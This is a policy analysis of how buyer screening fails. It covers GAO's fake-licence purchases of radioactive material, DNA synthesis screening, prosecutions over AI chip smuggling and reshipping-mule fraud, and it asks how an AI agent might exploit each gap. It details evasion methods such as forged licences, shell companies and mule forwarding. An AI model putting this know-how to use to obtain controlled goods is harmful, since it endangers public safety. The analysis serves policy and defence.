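Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) reports a later test in which GAO invented a law enforcement agency and applied to the Defense Logistics Agency, which gives surplus military equipment to police forces. GAO obtained about 100 controlled items worth $1.2 million. The invented agency's website cited a law that did not exist, so looking up the law would have exposed the deception.

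### Three tests with radioactive material

GAO has repeatedly tested the licensing system that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state regulators run for radioactive material. It described three tests in *Nuclear Security* (2007), *Nuclear Security* (2016) and *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022).

| Published | What GAO attempted | Result | What nobody verified | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
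| 2007 | A licence for a business that existed only on paper | A genuine licence, and sellers' commitments to supply a dangerous quantity after GAO altered it | That the business was real, and that the licence still said what the NRC had written | The NRC acted on all three of GAO's recommendations, but one of the changes was ineffective |
| 2016 | Licences for three fictitious companies | One licence and similar commitments from sellers; the controls worked in the other two cases | The same, in the case that succeeded | By July 2022, the NRC had implemented none of GAO's recommendations |
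| 2022 | Three orders with forged licences | Two deliveries, which GAO refused at handover; the third seller's enquiry exposed the forgery | That a regulator had issued the licence, in the two cases that succeeded | The NRC reminded sellers of the existing rules |

The third test, unlike the first two, examined only the sellers and not the regulators. It involved category 3 material, which is enough to injure someone permanently but less than ten times that amount. Sellers may rely on the buyer's copy of a licence for this quantity, but not for the larger quantities in categories 1 and 2. GAO's two successful orders depended on this rule.

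The failed order is the most informative of the three. The seller, a foreign company, checked the licence with the state regulator, although no US rule required it to and doing so was against its financial interest. The state recognised the forgery and told the FBI, which contacted GAO. The seller's enquiry prevented the purchase and led investigators to the buyer.

The other two sellers seem to have suspected nothing. GAO photographed their deliveries in November 2021 and March 2022, and the NRC learned of the operation that March, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The first purchase therefore appears to have gone undetected for about four months.

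Two successes in three orders give a very imprecise estimate of the success rate. Even if GAO had chosen the sellers at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 99%. Deciding what counts as an attempt is also difficult. GAO approached sellers on four other continents and dropped several possible purchases, mostly because they would not have tested border controls or would have broken its own safety conditions.

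### The licence-verification rule since 2022

GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licences with the regulator. The NRC agreed with the aim and had already begun work on a rule requiring sellers to contact the regulator directly or use the NRC's online system. GAO pointed out that the NRC could also order sellers to start phoning regulators straight away. NRC officials replied that they lacked a sufficient basis for such an order.

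The Commission did not approve the draft rule, announcing in March 2024 that it could not reach a decision. GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on security features that would make licences harder to forge, and now expects to finish it in early 2027.

The two agencies disagree mainly about which harms to count. GAO is concerned about dirty bombs, which use conventional explosives to spread radioactive material. The NRC considers prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which a category 3 quantity would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation, as well as economic damage that it estimates in the billions of dollars. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington that involved less than a category 3 quantity and cost $156 million.

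GAO has the better argument on this rule, because verification is cheap compared with even a small chance of such costs. It is also clearly practical, since NRC says that about 11,000 transfers of category 1 and 2 material a year need this kind of verification. Replacing paper licences altogether would be much harder. NRC considered this in 2008 and found it impractical and too expensive for some 20,000 licences.

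The NRC also says GAO agrees that the controls on categories 1 and 2 are effective, but GAO did not test them in 2022. It chose a smaller quantity because the larger ones require verification. This suggests the investigators expected the stricter check to stop them, but a failed attempt would have been stronger evidence that the controls work.

However, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) now proposes to relax several security rules, for example by requiring refresher training every three years instead of every year. None of its listed changes would add verification for category 3. In May, NRC (2026) proposed wider revisions to its rules on radioactive materials, also to reduce the burden on licence holders. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rules.

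### Comparing an agent with the investigators

The investigators made most of the 2009 purchases by email or through a website. The sellers saw written messages, a payment card and sometimes a document, all of which an AI agent could also have supplied. A seller that relies on the buyer's word that a licence is genuine would probably accept a fake one from an agent too.

But GAO's investigators also had an incorporated company, a working card, addresses where they could receive goods and, in 2022, a person to meet the delivery. An agent would need a principal or human intermediary to provide all of these. Its model might also refuse to take part, as the agent running Anthropic's office shop did when employees asked it for sensitive items.

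Getting a licence by correspondence alone has become harder. The NRC now says that every new applicant is screened and that applicants unknown to the regulator are subject to a site visit before they get a licence. An agent can answer an official's emails, but it would need premises and a convincing person for the visit. GAO has not published a covert test of the licensing process since 2016, so it is unclear how reliably these visits expose a fictitious company.

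Failed attempts are also riskier here than elsewhere. An agent that fails a CAPTCHA can usually try another, and emailing a careful company seller carries no penalty, but an order for radioactive material can lead to a call to the FBI. If, for illustration, each order had an independent one-in-three chance of being reported to the FBI, five orders would have an 87% chance of producing at least one report (1 − (2/3)⁵). The ability to make many attempts therefore helps an agent less against suppliers that report suspicious orders than against those that silently decline them.

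### The MIT test of DNA suppliers

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and the manufacturers post it to them. These suppliers can use two kinds of screening. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA with "sequences of concern", stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who is ordering. Companies began using screening software voluntarily in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

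In October 2023, researchers in Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sent disguised orders to 38 suppliers, and 36 accepted them, mainly because they did not recognise what had been ordered. The sample was much larger than any of GAO's, so the result is strong evidence that the weakness was widespread in 2023. However, it is a poor estimate of how often suppliers would miss a dangerous order in general, because specialists had designed these orders to get past screening.

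The test is weaker evidence about customer screening. Industry representatives objected that a legitimate organisation was behind the orders, so a supplier that checked the customer could reasonably have approved the sale. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as proof that anyone could have bought the same DNA, since a stranger with no laboratory or institution might have had trouble opening an account.

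The objection does not vindicate the system as a whole, because much of the customer screening depended on the sequence screening. Under the 2024 US framework, which drew on 2023 guidance, suppliers were to assess every customer's identity, including a name, institution and address, but had to verify that the customer was legitimate only if the order contained a sequence of concern (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). If the software missed the sequence, it did not trigger that further check.

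The two kinds of screening therefore offered less protection than two independent checks would. They also need different remedies because they fail for different reasons. Better software would recognise more sequences but would not expose a fictitious company, while stricter customer screening might stop that company even if the software missed what it was ordering.

### The US policy of November 2026

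The 2024 framework applied to recipients of federal life sciences funding and relied largely on suppliers' own declarations that they complied. In May 2025, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

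Under the new policy, federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last applying from October 2027. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, called "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also carry out know-your-customer checks, report flagged orders to the federal authorities and keep its records for at least eight years.

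The policy lists customer verification as a separate duty, so verification apparently no longer depends on a sequence being flagged. How much protection this adds will depend on what suppliers have to verify and against which records. GAO's fictitious company filled in forms without difficulty in 2009, and an AI agent would too. Calling a university's biosafety office would be a much stronger check, because the answer would come from someone other than the buyer.

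If a verified researcher lets an agent order from the laboratory's account, the main remaining safeguards are sequence screening and the records that could help investigators later.

Federal grantees who violate the U.S. DNA screening policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological security. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to supervise purchasing, but they would have no effect on a buyer who doesn't want a federal grant.

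### Buyers without federal funding

The policy's most serious gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, but nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

The people most likely to misuse synthetic DNA may well be outside federally funded science, and they can choose their suppliers. If most suppliers screen carefully, a dishonest buyer has a reason to look for one that doesn't. An agent could make that search easier, just as it could make it easier to find careless company sellers. The policy should still make misuse somewhat harder by reducing the number of suppliers that don't screen.

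*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other objections from scientists, first reported in the journal *Science*. Esvelt welcomes the policy but finds some of its key wording vague and criticises the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it applies only in the United States and does not cover other ways of modifying DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

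A future administration could also revise the policy without Congress. NTI wants a law that applies to all suppliers, whoever funds the buyer. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and is with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire, so NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

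The bills have unusual support from the industry they would regulate. The signatories of a June open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to sign, since firms that already screen have to compete with firms that save money by not doing so. Their support is more credible because it doesn't depend on goodwill.

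### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In October 2024, the UK government published voluntary guidance that asks suppliers to screen both sequences and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place binding duties on suppliers. These duties would apply regardless of who funds the buyer's research, which would avoid the main weakness of the American policy. But the proposal has no force until it becomes law, while the American policy already has a timetable and penalties.

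Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the US market could spread screening to other countries through economic incentives, without a treaty. The argument is stronger for large suppliers that want American university customers than for small ones that sell only locally, and a buyer trying to avoid screening could turn to the small ones.

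### Measuring how often the checks fail

A single successful undercover purchase shows that a check can fail. Estimating how often checks fail requires repeated tests on a representative sample of suppliers, counting refusals as carefully as successes. The new American policy could provide such an estimate for DNA, because NIST will send test orders to both screening services and suppliers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines would screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. The second target does not cover customer screening. A supplier could meet it and still sell to a fictitious company, so NIST would need separate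 tests with false customers, including some in which AI agents place the orders.

A public list of the suppliers that failed would help dishonest buyers choose where to order, and Monrad and colleagues also want those buyers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. NIST could avoid this risk by publishing an overall failure rate and giving each supplier its own results privately.

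## Enforcement records on export screening of online buyers

An American company that sells a controlled product abroad has legal duties that most of the domestic sellers in GAO's 2009 undercover purchases did not have. It may need a government licence for the sale, and it must refuse sanctioned customers. Most public evidence on how companies carry out these duties comes from settlements and prosecutions, so it mainly concerns cases where something went wrong.

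### How a seller screens an export order

The seller starts by classifying the product. As Fox explains in *Criminal Complaint* (2025), the US Commerce Control List gives each sensitive product a number based on its technical characteristics. Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the destination, the user and the use. In early 2025, for example, an exporter needed a licence to send Nvidia's H100 AI chip to China but not to Thailand.

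Sellers have to keep their classifications up to date because export rules change. The US government restricted AI chip exports in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, and announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, according to the news site The Wire China.

The next check is denied-party screening of the buyer, the recipient and the delivery address. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals covers people and companies that Americans generally may not deal with at all. The Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers foreign parties that sellers need a licence to supply.

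For the end-use check that follows, buyers of expensive equipment often sign a certificate in which they name the end user and promise not to send the goods to a restricted country.

Throughout, the seller watches for the "red flags" that BIS publishes, such as a product that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, or a freight company named as the final destination. The seller should resolve any red flag before shipping, although it does not prove that anything is wrong.

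An AI agent could fill in the forms and answer the emails. Red flags are a less predictable obstacle because someone at the seller has to notice that the answers are inconsistent.

### Why name matching produces so many false alarms

Comparing buyers' names with a list is difficult because names from Arabic, Chinese or Russian have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and many innocent people share a name with someone on a list. Screening software therefore has to flag near matches, which include many of the wrong people.

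Suppose a seller receives 1,000,000 orders, 100 of them from listed parties. Its software flags 95% of the listed parties' orders, but also flags 1% of everyone else's by mistake. That gives 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (999,900 × 0.01), or 10,094 in total, so about one alert in 106 is real.

At ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to check them all. Someone who has just cleared a hundred false alarms may also clear the real one by mistake.

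The seller can change how close a match must be, but every setting has a drawback. The second and third rows below are invented examples of this trade-off.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Listed parties missed | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 20 | 1,080 | 7.4% |
| 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,094 | 0.2% |

More information about the customer improves screening more than changing its settings does. A date of birth rules out most people who merely share a listed person's name, but online shops rarely ask for one.

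These detection rates also apply only when listed parties order in their own names. If half of the 100 ordered through unlisted companies, the software would catch about 48 of the 100 at 95% detection, instead of 95.

### The Amazon settlement

According to OFAC (2020), the Treasury office that enforces US sanctions, Amazon accepted orders between November 2011 and October 2018 from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, even though the order details showed where the goods were going. Amazon's screening software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea" because it recognised neither the city nor the alternative spelling. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies in other countries.

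In several hundred instances, the software missed correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. The trade-off between missed matches and false alarms could explain why it failed to recognise "Krimea", but does not explain well why it missed exact matches. OFAC concluded that the software did not fully analyse the relevant data, so some of these buyers passed the screening without hiding anything.

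Most of the goods were cheap consumer products, but some were personal security products for people at the Iranian embassies in Tokyo and Brussels. The sales came to about $269,000, and Amazon paid half that, $134,523. The legal maximum was $1.04 billion, but Amazon had reported the violations itself and OFAC did not consider them egregious. The gap between the maximum and the payment gives companies a strong reason to report their own violations, though the payment alone gives them little reason to improve their screening in advance. Amazon also agreed to hire more compliance staff and improve its software.

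The settlement can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't include the orders that Amazon's software correctly stopped. The software could have missed a large proportion of sanctioned customers even though the violations were a tiny share of Amazon's billions of transactions a year, because very few of its customers are under sanctions.

Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment, agreed in September 2020 to pay $473,157, a larger settlement than Amazon's but still a modest one, according to OFAC's table of penalties. The table's 16 penalties and settlements for that year total $23.6 million, and Amazon's accounts for less than 0.6% of that amount.

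### AI chips bought through a Houston company

Prosecutions for diverting AI chips provide much more detail about what buyers told sellers. In one, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

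The stated buyer, Hao Global, was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", a US attorney said at a news conference (KEDT, 2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the purchases.

In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards from the computer manufacturer Lenovo for $10.8 million. Each board could hold up to eight H100 chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that a US customer would use the boards, according to The Wire China's account of his plea agreement. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

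For the next order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The real customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It sent Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount.

A courier collected the first order in North Carolina and flew it from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. BIS agents detained part of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025. Later shipments went to warehouses around New York, where workers relabelled them. They left for Canada, probably on their way to China, with export paperwork that described them as generic parts.

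The purchases continued after the detention in Atlanta. Fox, a BIS agent, does not name the companies in his affidavit, but one of them matches Hao Global. On 14 March, about a month after the detention, that company arranged to collect more chips from the same seller's distribution centre. It is unclear whether the seller, Lenovo, knew about the detention, which would have been an obvious red flag. If it did not, the government had information that would have made Lenovo's own check much stronger.

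Agents uncovered the scheme after receiving information on 10 May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent went there two days later and found workers changing the labels. BIS then removed more than $30 million worth of equipment. The intended recipients thought the agent had stolen it, and someone connected to them paid $1 million into a government-controlled account to get it back.

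Neither Lenovo's end-use questions nor the export filings seem to have revealed the scheme. When agents searched the filings that May, they found two months of shipments to Canada with generic descriptions and no classification number. The listed exporter's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. The filings helped agents identify who was responsible once they had a reason to look, but apparently nobody had found them suspicious enough to investigate before.

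Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and paperwork. This defence is reasonable for the first order, and the court documents do not suggest that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. But the customer had almost no assets and was placing orders worth tens of millions of dollars on behalf of other users. Asking for its accounts, or contacting the supposed users directly, might well have exposed the lie.

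### Orders that met a stronger check

In another case, the companies involved did try to contact the user. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that three men tried to buy servers in the names of Thai companies. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million and signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China. He later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

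The seller became suspicious during its compliance review, noting that one person on the emails had a company in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai user and couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a second attempt in April 2024 in another Thai company's name. The Daily Signal, citing the criminal complaint, reports that Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro alerted federal law enforcement.

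The certificate made little difference because the buyers in both cases were willing to give false assurances. The Thai order failed when a second company looked for evidence from sources other than the buyer. An AI agent could sign the same certificate and might avoid copying the wrong people into an email. But it would have trouble producing a real Thai company that could pass the chipmaker's check.

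Checks at the user's premises can also fail, especially if the seller's own staff help the buyer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, together with a manager in the firm's Taiwan office and an outside broker, arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China.

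Supermicro's compliance team audited the supposed user in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the team saw non-working replicas, some of which the conspirators later prepared for a government inspection. The broker, Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is still at large.

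This deception suggests that an inspection protects a seller only if the inspectors can tell a working product from a copy. It required warehouses, thousands of fake machines and people to arrange them, so it is poor evidence of what an AI agent could do with only a browser.

### Who could see the warning signs

Two further cases involve similar stories about the buyer. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California technology company EarthMade. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces charges that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In a Florida case, two Americans and two Chinese nationals are accused of sending Nvidia chips to China, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.

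The table combines these with the earlier cases. Apart from the Hao Global purchases, most of the details are allegations.

| Case | Stated buyer or user | Warning sign | Where the goods went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | A US user, then a Thai AI company | A buyer with almost no assets | Partly to China; agents detained some |
| Thai orders | Two Thai companies | Nobody from the stated buyer in the emails | Nowhere; the sales failed |
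| Supermicro | A company in Southeast Asia | The seller's own executives helped to hide the user | Many to China |
| EarthMade | Permitted users outside China | $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | China, through Malaysia and Singapore |
| Florida | A real-estate company | No completed property deals | Bound for China |

The details of the EarthMade payments come from the indictment, as reported by Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. EarthMade's bank would have seen the payments, but the companies that sold EarthMade the servers may not have. Similarly, Hao Global's bank could see $1.5 million arrive from Hong Kong two days before the same sum went to Lenovo, while Lenovo saw only a deposit from a Texas company.

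Banks and sellers therefore hold different parts of the evidence. Their checks would be much stronger if they could compare what they know, but a bank usually can't tell a supplier about the buyer's other payments. In the case of the real-estate company, though, a seller could have asked why it needed AI chips without having to see any bank records.

### What enforcement files leave out

Enforcement files are a biased sample because they mostly cover schemes that failed. EconoTimes counts five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment, with 14 defendants, but the files don't show whether these are half of all such schemes or 1%. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China "how many more" there were like the one in Houston.

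The same bias affects the files' evidence on detection. A tip exposed the Houston scheme, but schemes with fewer workers, smaller shipments or more discreet participants may produce no tips and never reach a court, so the case doesn't show that tips are the best way to find smugglers. Someone using an AI agent to obtain a single controlled item would need far fewer helpers than these buyers did, so fewer people could report it.

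The files also leave out many successful checks, because there is usually no prosecution when a seller turns away a suspicious customer without reporting it. The Thai case is a partial exception, since the sellers reported the attempt. In the other cases, not every scheme failed at the start. According to Fox, the wider conspiracy behind the Houston purchases had begun by November 2023, about 18 months before agents visited the New Jersey warehouse.

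Journalists can find cases that prosecutors have not brought. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States obtaining advanced chips, which some then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. These transactions are not necessarily illegal, and journalists choose to investigate where they expect to find something.

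### The suspended 50% rule

A listed company can own another company with a different name, which a name comparison will miss. BIS tried to address this on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule. It extends the restrictions on certain listed parties to companies in which they hold at least 50%, even if those companies are not listed themselves.

BIS suspended the rule for one year on 10 November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China, so the rule's return may depend more on diplomacy than on whether sellers are ready.

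If the rule returns, sellers will have to find out who owns their customers as well as their customers' names. This would help with subsidiaries that declare their owners, but much less with companies like Fortune Global, whose only registered owner is a person named Wang Lei. The Wire China connected Fortune Global to a mainland Chinese company, Shengda, through an email address used to set up its website and a supplier's regulatory filings. Even if Shengda had been on a list, a search of Fortune Global's ownership records would not have found the link. This gap is larger because people can easily form a company without proving who owns it.

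Since 19 November 2026, BIS has generally required exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS cited the risk of diversion.

Under the new rule, an exporter who named a Thai AI company as the user would normally have to apply for a licence, so officials could examine the customer before the chips left the country. But the rule would not have applied to Hsu's first story, that a US customer would use the chips, because a domestic sale needs no export licence.

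### The burden on sellers

Sellers reasonably complain about how much work screening takes. The false-alarm example shows why even good software can leave a company with a year's worth of alerts. Ownership checks also take longer than name checks.

BIS has not yet answered the objections to the 50% rule. It extended the rule's suspension without considering the public comments, which it says it will take into account in later rules. It estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes and an electronic export filing takes three minutes. These estimates cover completing the forms. They probably understate the burden badly, because the slow part is finding out who owns a foreign company and whether it really wants the goods.

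OFAC replied in the Amazon case that large companies should have controls that match the speed and scale of their business, and should test them. This is convincing for Amazon, which failed to match correctly spelled names, and for sellers of expensive equipment. A hypothetical $5,000 visit to the customer would add less than 0.05% to the cost of Hao Global's first order. The same visit would cost 100 times as much as a $50 electronic part, so a small seller of cheap components could not check its customers this way.

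The best compromise is probably to keep automated checks for cheap goods and require independent confirmation of the user for the most sensitive or expensive ones. Some smuggling would continue. Heim argues that sellers should do more, but that eliminating smuggling would not be cost-effective.

Sellers also have commercial reasons to screen carefully. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that Supermicro's shares fell by more than a quarter, from $30.79 to $22.56, after prosecutors announced the alleged insider scheme and the Thai case in March 2026. A loss like that matters far more to a listed company than a penalty the size of Amazon's.

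Another option is to pay people who report violations, which would add no work to processing ordinary orders. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed The Wire China to a bipartisan bill that would give whistleblowers better incentives. More tips would help only if BIS could investigate them, and the bureau has been losing staff since the start of 2025.

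## Operational records of reshipping schemes

Card thieves have long moved small goods out of the United States through reshipping mules, people who receive parcels at home and forward them, often believing they have found an ordinary job. The thieves use much less infrastructure than the smugglers who bought AI chips through Houston, who relied on a shell company, couriers and warehouses. Reshipping schemes are probably the closest human precedent for an AI agent obtaining goods remotely, because the buyer usually lives abroad and never meets the person who takes the delivery.

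### How the goods reach a distant buyer

In a typical scheme, an operator sets up a website that resembles a shipping company's and advertises work-from-home jobs. Applicants upload identity documents, and those the operator accepts become mules. Card thieves pay the operator to use the mules. For example, a thief orders a laptop with a stolen card and has the retailer send it to a mule's home. The mule repacks the laptop, attaches a prepaid label from the website, and posts it to the thief, who resells it.

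Reshipping schemes developed in response to an effective restriction on where retailers would ship. Many American retailers had stopped shipping to Russia and Eastern Europe because so many orders from there were fraudulent, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a site run by the security journalist Brian Krebs. Using a mule's address gets around this kind of restriction, but several other checks still apply.

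| Check | Effect of a stolen card and a mule |
|---|---|
| Retailer's limits on where it ships | Satisfied, because the mule lives in a permitted country |
| Bank's KYC check | Satisfied earlier, by the real cardholder |
| 3-D Secure | Still in place if the issuer asks the cardholder to confirm |
| Retailer's customer screening | Still in place, since the retailer may find the order odd |
| Proof of delivery | Satisfied, because a real person accepts the parcel |
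| Licence verification | Still in place, because a mule's home is not a licensed site |
| Export and customs checks | Still in place for the second parcel |

The card supplies the money and a bank-verified name, while the mule supplies only an address and some labour. A buyer with a legitimate card could therefore use a mule just to hide where the goods were going. The retailer would be less likely to hear about a problem, because no cardholder would dispute the payment.

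The price of using a mule is a rough measure of how strong a barrier the delivery address is. In KrebsOnSecurity's worked example, a thief who buys $1,100 worth of goods pays about $550 to the reshipping service and $100 for the label. Getting the goods past the retailer's shipping limits costs more than half their price, whereas paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA costs less than half a cent. The stolen card costs $10 and the goods sell for $1,400 in Russia, so the thief still makes over $700. The example uses the highest fee, and services that handle cheaper goods charge $50 to $70 per parcel.

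### Records from seven websites

*Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) analysed records from seven reshipping websites that operated between 2010 and 2015. "Drop" is the criminals' word for a mule. The researchers, who included Krebs, worked with the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service. The sites' logs are better evidence than victims' complaints because they connect the card, the mule, the parcel sent to the mule and the parcel the mule sent on.

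The busiest site in the logs handled 5,996 packages in nine months, more than 20 a day. The packages came from 233 online shops and involved 4,208 cardholders, 881 mules and 108 card thieves. Apple products made up 57% of the goods, and laptops of all makes about 11%.

The records therefore firmly establish that a remote buyer can obtain a laptop through a stranger's home. They cover only ordinary consumer products, such as phones, cameras, clothes, vitamins and power tools, so they do not show whether the same is possible for licensed goods.

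Hao and colleagues estimate the busiest site's revenue at $7.3 million a year. The logs contain believable prices for 5,505 packages, worth $4.5 million in total, and the researchers projected the trend over a full year. The estimate measures the value of the goods, which the operator and the thieves shared, so the operator earned much less.

The logs can't show how often retailers' checks fail. Thieves added orders to the site after placing them, so an order that the retailer refused at checkout would normally not appear. The 5,996 packages might be most of the thieves' attempts or only a small fraction.

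### A job that ends before payday

Mules lasted about 30 days. One site promised them $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no sign that any mule was paid. One mule asked on the second day when the first cheque would come. The mule asked again on day 35, and the operator replied that all the remaining packages had to be shipped first. The mule asked once more the next day and got no answer.

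The average mule forwarded between five and 15 packages, depending on the site, though a few forwarded more than 50. Because operators abandoned mules so quickly, they had to recruit constantly. The busiest site had 881 mules in nine months, or nearly 100 new people a month. Abandoning mules saved operators a great deal in wages, but it also meant that a growing number of people had a grievance and remembered well what they had shipped.

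Mules lived all over the United States. California, Florida, Texas, Georgia and New York accounted for 44% of them, partly because those states have large populations. Georgia had the most per resident, about one mule for every 9,100 people. Hao and colleagues suggest that operators may target unemployed people, but their evidence is weak. Of the ten states with the most mules per resident, six had above-average unemployment in 2014 and four were below average.

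Operators did not entirely trust their mules, and they compensated the thief if a mule kept the goods, either with up to 15% of the goods' value or by forwarding the next package for free. If the authorities found the mule, the thief got nothing, because the operators classed this as an "act of God". Both kinds of loss apparently happened often enough to need a rule, but Hao and colleagues give no rate for either.

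### How postage exposed some mules

The second parcel needs a label, and the operators had surprising trouble paying for labels. Criminals forged them at first. When carriers learned to recognise the forgeries, the criminals bought genuine labels with stolen cards. Carriers then checked those cards more thoroughly, which stopped some shipments and exposed some mules. Post office clerks also asked mules where their labels had come from, which made the mules suspicious of their employer.

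Some operators responded by banning the use of stolen cards for postage and fining thieves up to $1,000 for doing so. Criminals switched to resellers of discounted labels, who charged $51.74 for a five-pound express parcel to Russia instead of the usual $72.55. Carriers' checks on labels costing less than $100 had sometimes stopped goods that retailers' checks on much larger payments had failed to stop.

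The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Emerging Counterfeit Label Trend* (2026) reports a significant increase in counterfeit postage since 2020 and describes a process the Postal Service introduced in 2023 to identify and divert packages with fake labels. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) lists counterfeit postage, but not reshipping, among the agency's five mission priorities. Screening for fake postage is at best an indirect check on reshipping, since it looks for unpaid labels rather than stolen goods.

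### Where the $1.8 billion estimate comes from

Hao and colleagues' best-known figure is that reshipping schemes take in $1.8 billion a year. They calculated it with a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If very few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake must contain many more fish than the ecologist caught.

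The researchers applied this to cardholders. During seven months for which they had records from two sites, thieves used the cards of 761 people through one site and 3,569 through the other. Three people appeared on both lists. The estimated number of victims in a year is then:

(761 × 3,569 ÷ 3) × (12 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.55 million

Multiplying this by an average loss of $1,157 per cardholder gives $1.8 billion.

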